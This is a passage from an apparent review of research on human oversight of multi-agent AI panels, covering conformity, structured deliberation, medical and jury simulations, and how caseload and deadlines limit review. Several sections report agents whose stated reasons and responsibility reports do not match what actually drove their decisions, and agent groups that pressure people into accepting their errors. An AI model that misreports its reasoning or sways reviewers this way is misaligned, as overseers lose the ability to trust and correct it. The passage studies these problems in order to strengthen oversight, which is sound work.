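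Following the majority helps when the majority has the better answer. In a group task where agents repeatedly selected cards, *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that a single switch to a worse majority answer could erase the advantage of having a good member, while a switch to a better one could turn a loss into a gain.

The simulated jury in Ersoz's *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) failed to reach a unanimous verdict in 17 of 18 runs and voted to acquit in the other. The experiment recreated the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades eleven others to acquit a young man accused of murder. Twelve agents played the jurors, and each was given the film's evidence, a personality, biases and, in most runs, an initial vote. In each run, either GPT-4o or Llama-4-Scout played all the parts.

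GPT-4o's jurors changed about one vote per run, even when Ersoz instructed them to weigh all the evidence fairly. The same instruction raised Llama's average from two changes to six. Ersoz suggests that GPT-4o was more rigid because its developer had trained it more heavily on people's ratings of its answers. The comparison can't establish this because the two models differ in many other ways, and Ersoz ran each combination of model and instructions only three times.

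A simpler explanation for much of the stubbornness is that the agents were playing stubborn people. A hospital that tells one agent to be "the cautious pharmacist" could produce the same effect by accident. The decision rule also matters, because the same discussion can look like deadlock under unanimity and like strong agreement under majority rule. When GPT-4o's jurors began at eleven to one for conviction, they changed so few votes that a simple majority would have convicted in every run.

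Discussion can also move a group's estimates outside the range its members started with. In Pokharel and Dantu's *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), three agents received a list of symptoms and gave a probability for each possible disease. Over five more rounds, each agent saw one other agent's answer and could revise its own. If agents only moved towards each other, a group that began with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 50% for a disease could never go above 50%. But the probability of the correct disease sometimes rose above every starting value.

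Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden anchor, an unstated belief that pulls on an agent throughout the discussion. At each round:

new opinion = old opinion + α × (neighbour's opinion − old opinion) + β × (anchor − old opinion)

Suppose an agent is at 40%, its neighbour is at 50% and its anchor is at 90%. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.3, the agent moves up by 2 points towards its neighbour and by 15 points towards its anchor. It ends the round at 57%, which is higher than either it or its neighbour started.

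Nobody can observe an anchor directly, so Pokharel and Dantu estimated it from some runs and tested whether it predicted opinion changes in others. For Llama-3.1-70B, the anchor model explained 44% of the variation in opinion changes, compared with about 5% for models without a hidden anchor. It had no clear advantage for Qwen3-32B and made the predictions much worse for gpt-oss-20b. The experiment covered only ten diseases, with 30 runs per model, but it gives an overseer some reason to compare the agents' first opinions with their final one, because a large shift may have come from something that no agent argued for.

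### Do structured discussions work better?

AI agents that discuss a question freely can lose information that an overseer needs. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, found that as agents talked, they dropped facts and their views became more alike. One response is to make the agents follow a procedure and record their disagreements.

Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, built such a procedure around 14 types of contribution, including proposing, challenging, giving evidence and revising one's own view. Four agents have different roles. One defines the problem, one looks for new options, one attacks the proposals and one combines the results. Each agent gives its own view before it sees the others'. The session always ends with a decision record, even if the agents still disagree. The record contains:

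- the chosen option
- the remaining objections
- a minority report, which preserves the dissenting view
- the conditions under which the group should reopen the decision

For a treatment plan, the record might contain a recommendation for surgery, one agent's concern about the patient's kidneys, and an instruction for the hospital to reconsider if a new blood test is abnormal. The physician would have something specific to check, though she would need time to read the record.

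Prakash tested the procedure on 45 tasks using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the 40 non-routine tasks, it scored 0.95 points higher than free debate. Its average score was highest (9.56) when each agent had a different part of the information and lowest (5.39) on routine decisions. But a single agent scored 0.60 points higher overall. The procedure also used about 62 times as many tokens, the pieces of words that language models process and that providers usually charge for.

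The decision record is therefore the main reason to use this procedure, but Prakash did not test whether it helps a human reviewer. The record contained a minority report in 98% of sessions. A physician who receives an objection with nearly every plan can't treat its presence as a warning, so she would have to judge whether each objection is serious.

*TumorBoard* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a system for brain tumours. Specialist agents for subjects such as radiology and molecular diagnosis had to link each claim to a source in a shared record. Another agent looked for contradictions, and a safety check could block a recommendation or refer it to a person. The test used 360 cases built from public data or written by experts. Every system had the same token budget, which matters because an AI committee may do better than one agent simply by using more computing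 power.

Liu and colleagues scored the recommended actions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and unnecessary actions. A single agent that planned and criticised its own answer scored 0.694. A group of agents that talked freely scored 0.708, a structured group without the safety check 0.741, and the full system 0.772. Having several agents talk raised the score only slightly, and most of the improvement came from the structure.

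Removing the record of claims and sources raised the rate of unsupported consensus, where agents agree without evidence, from 2.5% to 7.9%. Removing the safety check raised the rate of harmful recommendations from 3.9% to 11.7%, though the check also increased unnecessary referrals by 4.3 percentage points. The results are encouraging, but constructed cases have clearer answers than many real ones, and no physician used the system to treat a patient.

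### How close do AI panels come to real tumour boards?

A harder test uses cases that doctors discussed in real meetings. *OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects 611 cases from 219 tumour board recordings on YouTube, including the prostate case above. For each test case, a model received a summary and the slides, then had to simulate the whole discussion, playing every specialist, and reach a conclusion. Another AI model rated from 1 to 5 how well that conclusion matched the real board's.

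The best model scored 2.78. Models did better when they answered only one question that a real specialist had faced during the meeting, but the top score was still only 3.43. On this easier task, the share of answers containing a critical error ranged from 5.6% to 43.5% across models.

A panel with a low match to the real board can still give good advice, because two competent boards may choose different treatments for the same patient. Li and colleagues compared the models' conclusions with the doctors' decisions, not with the patients' outcomes. The doctors may also have known things that were not on the slides. Still, it would be risky to let such a panel replace a tumour board on this evidence. The test doesn't show whether the simulated discussion helped, because Li and colleagues did not ask the same models for a conclusion without one. It also doesn't show whether separate agents would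 have done better than one model playing every part.

### Do agents' reports explain their behaviour?

An overseer who doubts a panel's verdict may want to ask the agents how they reached it. Their answers are useful only if they reflect what actually influenced the decision.

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied this indirectly with a two-player game. Each player chose one of nine locations. More distant locations offered larger rewards but a higher risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the outcome. Each player then said how much of the credit or blame was their own. The researchers ran the game with 800 agents, all based on Llama-3.3-70B but with different attitudes to risk, and compared them with 764 people who had played it earlier.

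Both the people and the agents moved towards their partners' preferences, so the results looked similar on average. But people also responded to their partner's latest move, and the agents showed no detectable sign of doing so. Two agents can therefore reach a compromise without responding to each other's moves, though an overseer might assume they did.

The agents' reports of responsibility were only weakly related to how they had behaved. People who gave more weight to their partner's interests were less inclined to claim more credit for successes than blame for failures, with a correlation of −0.25. For the agents, the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04 once the researchers controlled for the distance between the partners' choices. Okada and colleagues warn against relying on such reports for oversight. The warning is reasonable, although they tested only one model and asked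 for ratings of responsibility, not explanations. The link was also fairly weak in people.

The simulated jury provides more direct evidence on whether agents' stated reasons explain their votes. In every run, the agents cited at least six of the eight pieces of evidence, but the number they cited did not predict how many votes changed. Ersoz concluded that the agents recited the evidence without being influenced by it. A transcript full of relevant facts can therefore mislead readers about how the group reached its verdict.

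A better way to test a stated reason is to change the facts and run the case again. If an agent gives kidney disease as its reason for rejecting a drug, the hospital can remove the disease from a copy of the patient's file. If the agent still rejects the drug, kidney disease was not the deciding factor. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they deleted a decisive finding from their brain tumour cases. The system held back its recommendation in 84.2% of the unsafe cases, but 5.8% of its recommendations were harmful, up from 3.9% with complete files.

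## How does agreement among AI agents sway the person?

Suppose four AI agents have approved a treatment plan, but the physician who must sign it thinks it is a bad one. She might sign it anyway because she decides the agents are probably right, which is called informational conformity. Or she might sign it to avoid standing apart from them, perhaps while still believing they are wrong, which is called normative conformity.

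A physician may sign off on a decision because the agents' agreement persuades them, or because they think the agents are wrong but don't want to be the only member who objects. These two problems call for different remedies. Telling the physician how often the agents share mistakes could correct misplaced trust in their agreement, but it would do little for a physician who already thinks the agents are wrong.

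### When is it reasonable to follow a unanimous panel?

If K independent advisers are each right with probability p, they are all right with probability p^K and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^K. From this, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, derive the probability that a unanimous panel is right:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^K)

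When four independent agents, each 80% accurate, agree on one of two equally likely answers, the chance that they are right is 99.6%. If the agents are exact copies, it stays at 80%. For real agents the chance falls in between, because even those from different providers share errors, as Hossain and colleagues found.

The physician's own opinion is evidence too. The last column of the table assumes that she judges 75% of plans correctly and that her errors are independent of the agents'. The middle row uses Li and Hai's model.

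| Relation between the agents' errors | Chance that a unanimous panel is right | Chance that it is right when the physician disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 92.7% | 80.9% |
| Exact copies | 80.0% | 57.1% |

In all three rows the panel is more likely to be right than the physician. But if good and bad plans are equally common and a bad operation does ten times as much harm as missing a good one, she should approve only when the plan is at least 91% likely to be good. Approval from the independent agents would meet that standard despite her doubts. Approval from either of the other two panels would not, so a physician who mistook near copies for independent advisers would approve operations that she should stop.

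Correlation neglect is the mistake of counting overlapping evidence more than once. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models it for one person and one AI system. If a physician and several AI agents have all read the same misleading scan, for example, the agents' agreement with one another is worth less than it seems, and so is her agreement with them.

A person can't tell from a unanimous vote whether the agents are all right or all wrong, but how often the agents agree provides a clue. Four independent agents, each 80% accurate, would be unanimous in 41% of cases, compared with 63% if their errors had a correlation of 0.6. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing a panel's actual disagreement with the disagreement expected from independent agents, after allowing for easy cases and differences in accuracy. Their paper is purely mathematical, so it shows how informative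 agreement is but not how people respond to it.

### Do people mistake one source for two?

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to agreement that carries no information. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. For each car, GPT-5.1 gave one verdict based on photographs, another based on technical specifications, and an overall verdict based on both. Everyone saw the overall verdict, and a randomly chosen half also saw the other two.

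The researchers selected the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed. Participants still found agreement persuasive. When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

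This evidence concerns people advised by a single AI model, not a committee, and the wrong advice with agreeing verdicts involved only eight cars. But random assignment makes it fairly clear that the display itself changed people's decisions. A hospital that shows its physician four approvals from one underlying model may make it easier for the physician to make the same mistake.

### How much does one dissenter change?

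The most detailed experiment on agreement within AI panels comes from Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*. It also studied people advised by AI, who kept the final say. The 348 participants were online workers, and each judged 50 cases of one kind:

- whether a person in US data from around 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year
- whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years
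- whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again

Participants gave a first answer, read the advice and then gave a final answer. In the main study, 260 participants had one, three or five advisers. Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple model that reaches a prediction through a series of questions about the case. GPT-4o put the tree's reasons into words. Every tree was right in 35 of the 50 cases (70%), while participants' first answers were right 64% of the time.

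Final answers were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The reoffending task showed no clear difference. Five advisers did not clearly improve accuracy over one on any task.

Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect than the number of advisers. The table shows the results for panels of three when the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

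| Task | Kept a right answer against a wrong unanimous panel | Kept a right answer against a wrong two-to-one majority | Corrected a wrong answer after a right unanimous panel | Corrected a wrong answer after a right two-to-one majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

People abandoned most of their correct answers when a unanimous AI panel contradicted them, but kept most of those answers when one agent dissented. Accepting a wrong AI recommendation is called overreliance.

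The dissenter also made people less willing to accept good advice. Some of that caution is justified, because if three independent advisers are each 70% accurate, a two-to-one majority is right only 70% of the time, compared with 93% for a unanimous panel. But when participants had initially disagreed with the majority, their final accuracy was 6 to 9 percentage points lower with a split panel than with a unanimous one. Dissent made them rely less on the panel but did not make them better at recognising its mistakes.

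The results with five advisers were less consistent. With a single dissenter, the share of right answers that people kept rose from 20% to 51% on the income task but fell from 58% to 50% on the reoffending task. When the panel split three to two, the advice did not clearly improve accuracy on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and too much information. A three-to-two vote is also weak evidence, so even a careful reader would have gained little from it.

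The experiment's main weakness is that Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign agreement at random. A panel was unanimous whenever its trees happened to agree, so the unanimous and split panels advised on different cases. A case that misleads three trees may also make a person less sure of her right answer, so differences between the cases could explain some of the gap between 21% and 60%. Mishra and colleagues avoided this problem and found a smaller effect in the same direction.

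The setting also differs from a treatment committee. The participants were not experts, and the trees could not discuss a case or answer questions. A physician knows more about treatments than these participants knew about defendants in Florida, so she may keep to her own judgment more often. But agents that can reply to her objections may be harder to resist than a fixed explanation.

### Does confidence protect her?

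*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a physician who is sure of her opinion is safe from this influence. In the study, 377 people looked at photographs of faces and estimated how likely each person was to be over 21. They then saw an AI system's prediction of whether the person was over or under 21, and could revise their estimate.

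Participants' estimates moved most when the AI contradicted a confident view. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, someone who is nearly certain should usually move less than someone who is unsure. Participants had only one adviser, so this effect doesn't depend on group pressure. These shifts may be a sensible response to a careless first estimate, but they suggest that a strong initial opinion does little to protect people against contradictory advice.

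In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, advice also changed people's confidence. With three advisers, average confidence on the income task rose from 3.90 to 4.41 out of 6 after unanimous advice and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 after split advice. An overseer who has followed a unanimous panel may therefore feel surer of her decision than she did before reading the panel's advice.

### Can AI agents create social pressure?

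In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran what was, to their knowledge, the first study of both kinds of conformity towards groups of AI agents. Earlier experiments had used groups of robots. Just over 90 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, which supported the participant's opinion on one topic and opposed it on the other.

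The experiment varied the number of speakers but kept the arguments the same. In one condition a single agent presented all the arguments, and in the others three or five agents took turns presenting them. Extra arguments therefore could not explain any difference between the conditions.

When three agents disagreed with a participant, the participant's opinion shifted towards their side by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale. When a single agent disagreed, opinions moved 0.16 points away from the agent's side. The shift with five agents was not clearly different from the shift with one. Song and colleagues suggest that five agents felt so pushy that some people resisted them, but they did not measure this resistance directly.

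People reported more pressure to agree when three or five agents opposed them than when one did, with average ratings of about 3.8 and 2.9 out of 7. In written answers, the share who mentioned pressure rose from 3% with one agent to 12% with three and 20% with five. One participant compared the agents to a high school clique. But with more agents, people did not report being more influenced by them as a source of accurate information.

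These results suggest normative conformity, although the groups had only about 30 people each. The five-agent group was also about seven years younger on average than the others. Younger participants in that group tended to report more pressure, so age may explain part of the difference.

Tsuchiya and Baba's participants described both motives. One wrote that the majority "seemed more correct", and another felt obliged to go along with it. Their average ratings of pressure were low, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. People who felt more pressure switched to the panel's answer more often in only one of the nine groups, which could easily be chance with so many groups tested. For the remaining 88 participants, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone, but this changed neither accuracy nor reliance on average.

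The type of question may explain the difference between the two experiments. Predictions about income have right answers, so a majority looks like evidence. Whether society should allow self-driving cars is partly a question of values, where agreement among machines is weaker evidence of who is right. A treatment committee faces both kinds of question, since it must predict whether a drug will damage a patient's kidneys and judge whether three more months of life are worth the side effects.

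### What happens when agents outnumber people?

In the experiments so far, the person received advice or took part in a scripted discussion. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and AI agents into the same group as equal members. This setup is closer to a mixed committee, although the groups did not vote, had no overseer and had no correct answer to reach.

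Each group had 24 members, who spent 40 rounds describing the same abstract shape. In each round, members formed new random pairs, and each wrote a sentence without seeing their partner's. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned people more money, so the group had a reason to settle on a common description. People knew a partner might be an AI agent but not how many agents were in the group.

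Chen and colleagues recruited 127 people. Five groups had different shares of agents, and the researchers measured how similar the members' final descriptions were.

| Share of agents | People | Agents | Similarity compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | Baseline |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 23% lower |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 15% lower |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 4% higher |

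When a group had only a few agents, they fitted in with the people and seemed to help the group agree. When agents made up one-third or one-half of the group, the people and the agents diverged. At three-quarters, the group agreed again, but it followed the agents' way of describing the shape. The group with three agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 agents preferred "triangle" and "square".

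The six people in that last group agreed less with its final description than the 21 people in the group with three agents did. They had adopted a common wording they did not much like. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a person who helped to produce a consensus endorses it. The committee of four agents and one physician has an even higher share of agents, 80%.

The agents had an advantage because they described the shape in similar ways from the start and changed their wording less than people did in the early rounds. To test how much this behaviour mattered, Chen and colleagues ran three more groups in which one-third of the members were agents. In one group, they told the agents to adopt their partners' wording. That group reached about the same level of agreement as before, but the ratio of the agents' influence on its ideas to their influence on its words fell from 0.60 to 0.34.

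In another group, the agents had instructions to keep using their own wording. Agreement fell by a further 10%, but the ratio rose to 1.30. These agents made consensus harder to reach but had more control over its content. In the third group, a smaller, less capable model played the agents. It was less consistent from round to round, and the group reached much stronger agreement than with the original model.

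These findings are tentative because there was only one group for each condition. A phrase that is popular in an early round can spread through a whole group, so a second group with the same number of agents might have ended differently. Statistical tests that compare individual members can't rule this out, because the members influenced one another. The results for the highest share of agents also come from only six people. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, so a more varied set of agents might have started with less of an advantage.

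### Does it matter if the panel is usually right?

Despite these worries, a physician who follows a panel more accurate than she is will make more accurate decisions on average. Two experiments support this. Even in Mishra and colleagues' best condition, participants were right 66.9% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, unanimous advice from three advisers also raised accuracy on the reoffending and dating tasks, though not on the income task.

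The average weights every decision equally, but an overseer matters most when the panel is wrong. Suppose four agents always agree with one another and the physician judges 75% of plans correctly before seeing their verdict. Suppose also that her errors are independent of theirs and that she responds to them as Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did on the dating task. She then keeps 32% of her right answers when the panel is wrong and corrects 59% of her wrong answers when it is right.

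| Out of 1,000 plans | Panel with 80% accuracy | Panel with 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plans she judges correctly before the advice | 750 | 750 |
| Plans she judges correctly after the advice | 766 | 865 |
| Panel errors she recognises before the advice | 150 | 38 |
| Panel errors she still recognises after the advice | 48 | 12 |

In both columns, her accuracy improves but she loses about two-thirds of her ability to catch the panel's errors. The improvement is larger with the better panel, so the loss is easier to overlook. A hospital that recorded only her overall accuracy would conclude that the advice had improved her judgment, and would miss that she had become worse at catching the panel's errors.

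The same thing happened in Mishra and colleagues' experiment. When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points where the advice was correct and lowered it by 12.5 points where the advice was wrong. Overall accuracy still rose by 3.8 points, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

The physician can't solve this problem by refusing to change her mind, because she would then oppose 200 of the 80% panel's right verdicts along with 150 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on what follows an objection. If an objection only leads to another blood test, 200 unnecessary ones may be acceptable for the sake of catching 150 errors, but if each one denies a patient treatment, they do much more harm.

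## How does time pressure limit human review?

A physician who resists the agents' influence still needs time to check whether they are wrong. A deadline can leave her too little time in a single case, such as when a stroke patient needs treatment within the hour. Even when nothing is urgent, her caseload can be too large, because 60 ordinary plans may be more than she can read in a day. AI agents can also act faster than she reads, taking several more steps before she understands one. All three problems can occur at once, as in wartime targeting.

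Different kinds of time pressure need different remedies. A second reviewer can take half of a heavy caseload but can't give a stroke patient another hour. If agents work faster than the first reviewer can read, a second who reads no faster won't keep up either unless the agents pause for review.

### How many cases can one physician review?

A reviewer can keep up only if

cases × time per case ≤ reviewer time

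Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, applies this condition to institutions such as patent offices and courts, but calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis because nobody has measured their review capacity. For one person reading documents, the condition is a matter of simple arithmetic.

Suppose four AI agents each write an 800-word opinion on every treatment plan, and a physician reviews them. At 240 words a minute, she needs 13.3 minutes to read the 3,200 words for each case, so she can cover 18 cases if she has 240 minutes a day for review. If 60 cases arrive in a day, she has four minutes for each, enough to read 960 words, or slightly more than one of the four opinions.

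Even 18 is optimistic, because it leaves no time for anything except reading the opinions. Naito divides the work on each item into recognising what kind of statement it is, judging it by the right standard, and responding. For example, a reviewer can compare a potassium level with the laboratory record, but she has to use her own medical judgement to assess a claim that the patient would tolerate surgery.

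Refusing a plan can take her much longer than approving it, which may take one click. Suppose she refuses six of the 60 plans and spends ten minutes explaining each refusal. That takes an hour and leaves her three minutes to read each case instead of four. The busier she is, the more her other patients lose when she objects.

People seem to object less when objecting takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Labelling data is far less serious than approving an operation, but a physician who has to write a page for every refusal has the same incentive not to refuse.

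### What does each way out cost?

The hospital could limit the physician to 18 cases a day so that she has time to read all four opinions on each. But if 60 new cases arrive every day, the queue of waiting patients would grow by 42 a day, and the hospital would soon have to treat some patients without the committee.

The hospital could also add reviewers. Reading 60 cases takes 800 minutes, so it would need four physicians with 240 minutes each. This would take twelve more hours of physicians' time every day, which they could otherwise spend with patients.

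Extra reviewers also help only temporarily if the workload keeps growing. Naito calculates that doubling a fixed review capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years when the workload grows by 30% a year. Such growth is most likely where anyone can submit work. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A hospital's caseload depends on its number of patients, so Naito accepts that additional reviewers may keep pace there. But each case can still take longer to review. If the hospital adds a fifth agent that writes another 800 words, the physician can cover only 14 cases a day.

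Shorter records would let the reviewer see all 60 cases in 240 minutes, but each agent would have to cut its opinion from 800 words to 240. If an agent has misread a scan, the cuts may remove the sentence that would have revealed the mistake.

With sampling, a reviewer reads the full record of each case she checks but leaves most cases unread. Suppose six of the 60 plans are bad, and the physician reads a random 18 while the rest take effect. She has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one bad plan, so she will probably learn that the agents make mistakes. But on average she sees only 1.8 of the six, and the other 4.2 take effect unread. She could protect more patients by reading the riskiest cases instead, if the hospital can reliably identify them.

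None of these measures is enough when the physician has to follow the agents while they work. Suppose each of the four agents sends an 80-word message every ten seconds. Together they write 1,920 words a minute, eight times her reading speed, so she would need 40 minutes to read a five-minute discussion. Eight physicians could divide the messages among themselves, but none of them would follow the whole discussion.

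Organisations could make the agents wait for human reviewers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that organisations set a maximum load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds that limit, they should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Slowing the agents gives up some of the speed that made them attractive, but it is the most direct way to let a person intervene before the agents act.

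### Do people rely more on AI under a deadline?

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of time pressure with puzzles about sick aliens. Online participants read a list of symptoms and a set of rules, then chose a medicine. The best medicine earned one point and an acceptable but inferior one half a point. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

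Some participants saw the advice before they answered. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answers. In a mixed group, participants received advice before answering, after answering or not at all, varying at random from puzzle to puzzle. Another group never received advice. Participants under time pressure saw one clock for the whole session and another for each puzzle, which turned red if they exceeded the recommended limit of 60 seconds. They could still continue past that limit.

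The table shows results from the second of two experiments, in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without the clocks. Overreliance is the share of the AI's inferior or wrong recommendations that participants followed.

| AI advice | Overreliance, no clocks | Overreliance, clocks | Score, no clocks | Score, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the person's answer | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
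| After the person's answer | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |
| Mixed | 50% | 44% | 73% | 73% |
| None | – | – | 66% | 51% |

When people saw the advice first, time pressure clearly increased overreliance and cut the average time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41. When they had to answer before seeing the advice, overreliance rose less under time pressure, but they took 55 seconds per puzzle, 14 seconds longer than when the advice came first.

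Scores fell by only about three points in both groups, compared with 15 points for people without AI. As with unanimous advice, average accuracy therefore hid the fact that people accepted the AI's mistakes more readily. But half of the AI's bad recommendations were mild mistakes, because the medicines worked but were not the best.

The other experiment gave a less clear result. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks, and overreliance on advice that came first rose only from 51% to 56%, which could easily be chance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked against the clocks kept up the faster pace after they were removed, which would hide some of the effect of time pressure. This also suggests that a rushed morning could affect how a physician reviews cases in a quiet afternoon, although a few minutes of puzzles are weak evidence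 for that.

Time pressure can reduce people's reliance on AI as well as increase it. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work by Cao and others, in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced their reliance on it. One plausible explanation is that hurried people keep whichever answer came first, whether it was the AI's or their own.

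Experts have shown a similar but smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, most of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

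Rosbach and colleagues measured how far the experts moved from their first estimates towards the AI's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. The countdown raised the average from 0.48 to 0.54. It did not change how often a wrong AI estimate turned a right judgement into a wrong one, which happened in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition. A judgement counted as right if it placed the image on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

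The mistakes may have become larger, though. In those 19 assessments, the experts' average distance from the true percentage was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. With so few cases, a handful of difficult images could explain the difference. Across all images, the AI reduced the average error under the countdown from 15.3 points to 12.2, but some of this improvement may have come from practice, because the experts had already seen every image without AI.

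In both studies, one person received advice from one AI system. A physician reviewing opinions from four agents has more to read in the same time, and agreement among the agents may also sway her. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in pathology usually comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown.

### What happens when the caseload sets the time?

The best evidence on heavy caseloads comes from the United States patent office, where people review people's applications without AI agents. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied 1.4 million applications. The office gives examiners fewer hours per application as they rise through the pay grades. For an application about artificial intelligence, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14.

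Frakes and Wasserman found that as promotions cut the hours patent examiners had for each application by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. Senior examiners might differ from junior ones in other ways, so the study followed the same examiners through their promotions and allowed for their years of experience. The patent office also assigns applications largely at random within each technical field, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have simply received better ones. Some promotions also let examiners sign off decisions without a supervisor, but others reduced the hours without changing the supervision.

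The additional patents also seem to have been worse. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions. They also made fewer obviousness rejections, which take especially long because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents. Owners renewed the resulting patents less often, and later patents cited them less. Fewer renewals and citations are only indirect signs of invalidity, since a valid patent can also be commercially worthless. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, and infer from this that some of the additional patents were invalid.

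Less time probably led to more grants because the law requires examiners to grant an application unless they give a reason for rejecting it, which makes rejecting more work than granting. If examiners had to justify grants instead, overloaded examiners might well reject too many applications. A hospital that lets plans go ahead unless the physician writes an objection creates the same pressure to approve.

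Courts face a similar problem with default judgments, which a creditor can win when the debtor never responds. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends its staff up to 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year. Staff attorneys spend an average of four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen legal requirements, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). The files average about 55 pages, which leaves less than five seconds per page.

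Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court granted the judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. Their research assistants spent an average of 14.1 minutes on each case. The audit doesn't prove that lack of time caused the court's errors, because the assistants also had detailed checklists that the staff did not.

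The researchers then tested an AI assistant with 66 law students, who each reviewed 12 cases and had at most ten minutes for each. Half of the students, chosen at random, received the assistant's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the file and links to the quoted pages. The last column of the table shows the results for these students.

| Requirement | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
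|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

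Average accuracy across the seven requirements was about 88% for people alone, 93% for the AI alone and 94% for people with the AI. The AI also made people about 26% faster. It helped most with requirements that involve searching many pages, probably because checking a quotation is quicker than finding it.

People added only about one percentage point to the AI's accuracy, and Worledge and colleagues could not rule out chance. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model, and people might add even less to a newer one. But average accuracy mostly reflects valid cases, and reviewers are there to catch the invalid ones. When a case had a fatal defect, people caught it in 8 of 11 reviews alone and 9 of 11 with AI. When the creditor had asked for too much, they caught it in 11 of 18 reviews alone and 17 of 18 with AI. The assistant seems to have made people better at catching creditors' errors,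 although these numbers are small.

People using the AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they judged those cases correctly slightly less often than people working without it. They had two and a half times as long as court staff normally do. With only the usual four minutes, they might not have had time to open the quoted pages, and their accuracy could have fallen towards the AI's. Or the assistant might have helped even more, because unaided reviewers would not have finished. The experiment can't show which would happen, though that matters most to an overloaded court.

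The experiment also favoured creditors by default, because the website marked any requirements a student didn't finish in time as satisfied. That is a reasonable way to simulate an overworked office, but it means that "satisfied" could record either the student's judgement or a requirement left unfinished when time ran out.

### What can a reviewer check in a few minutes?

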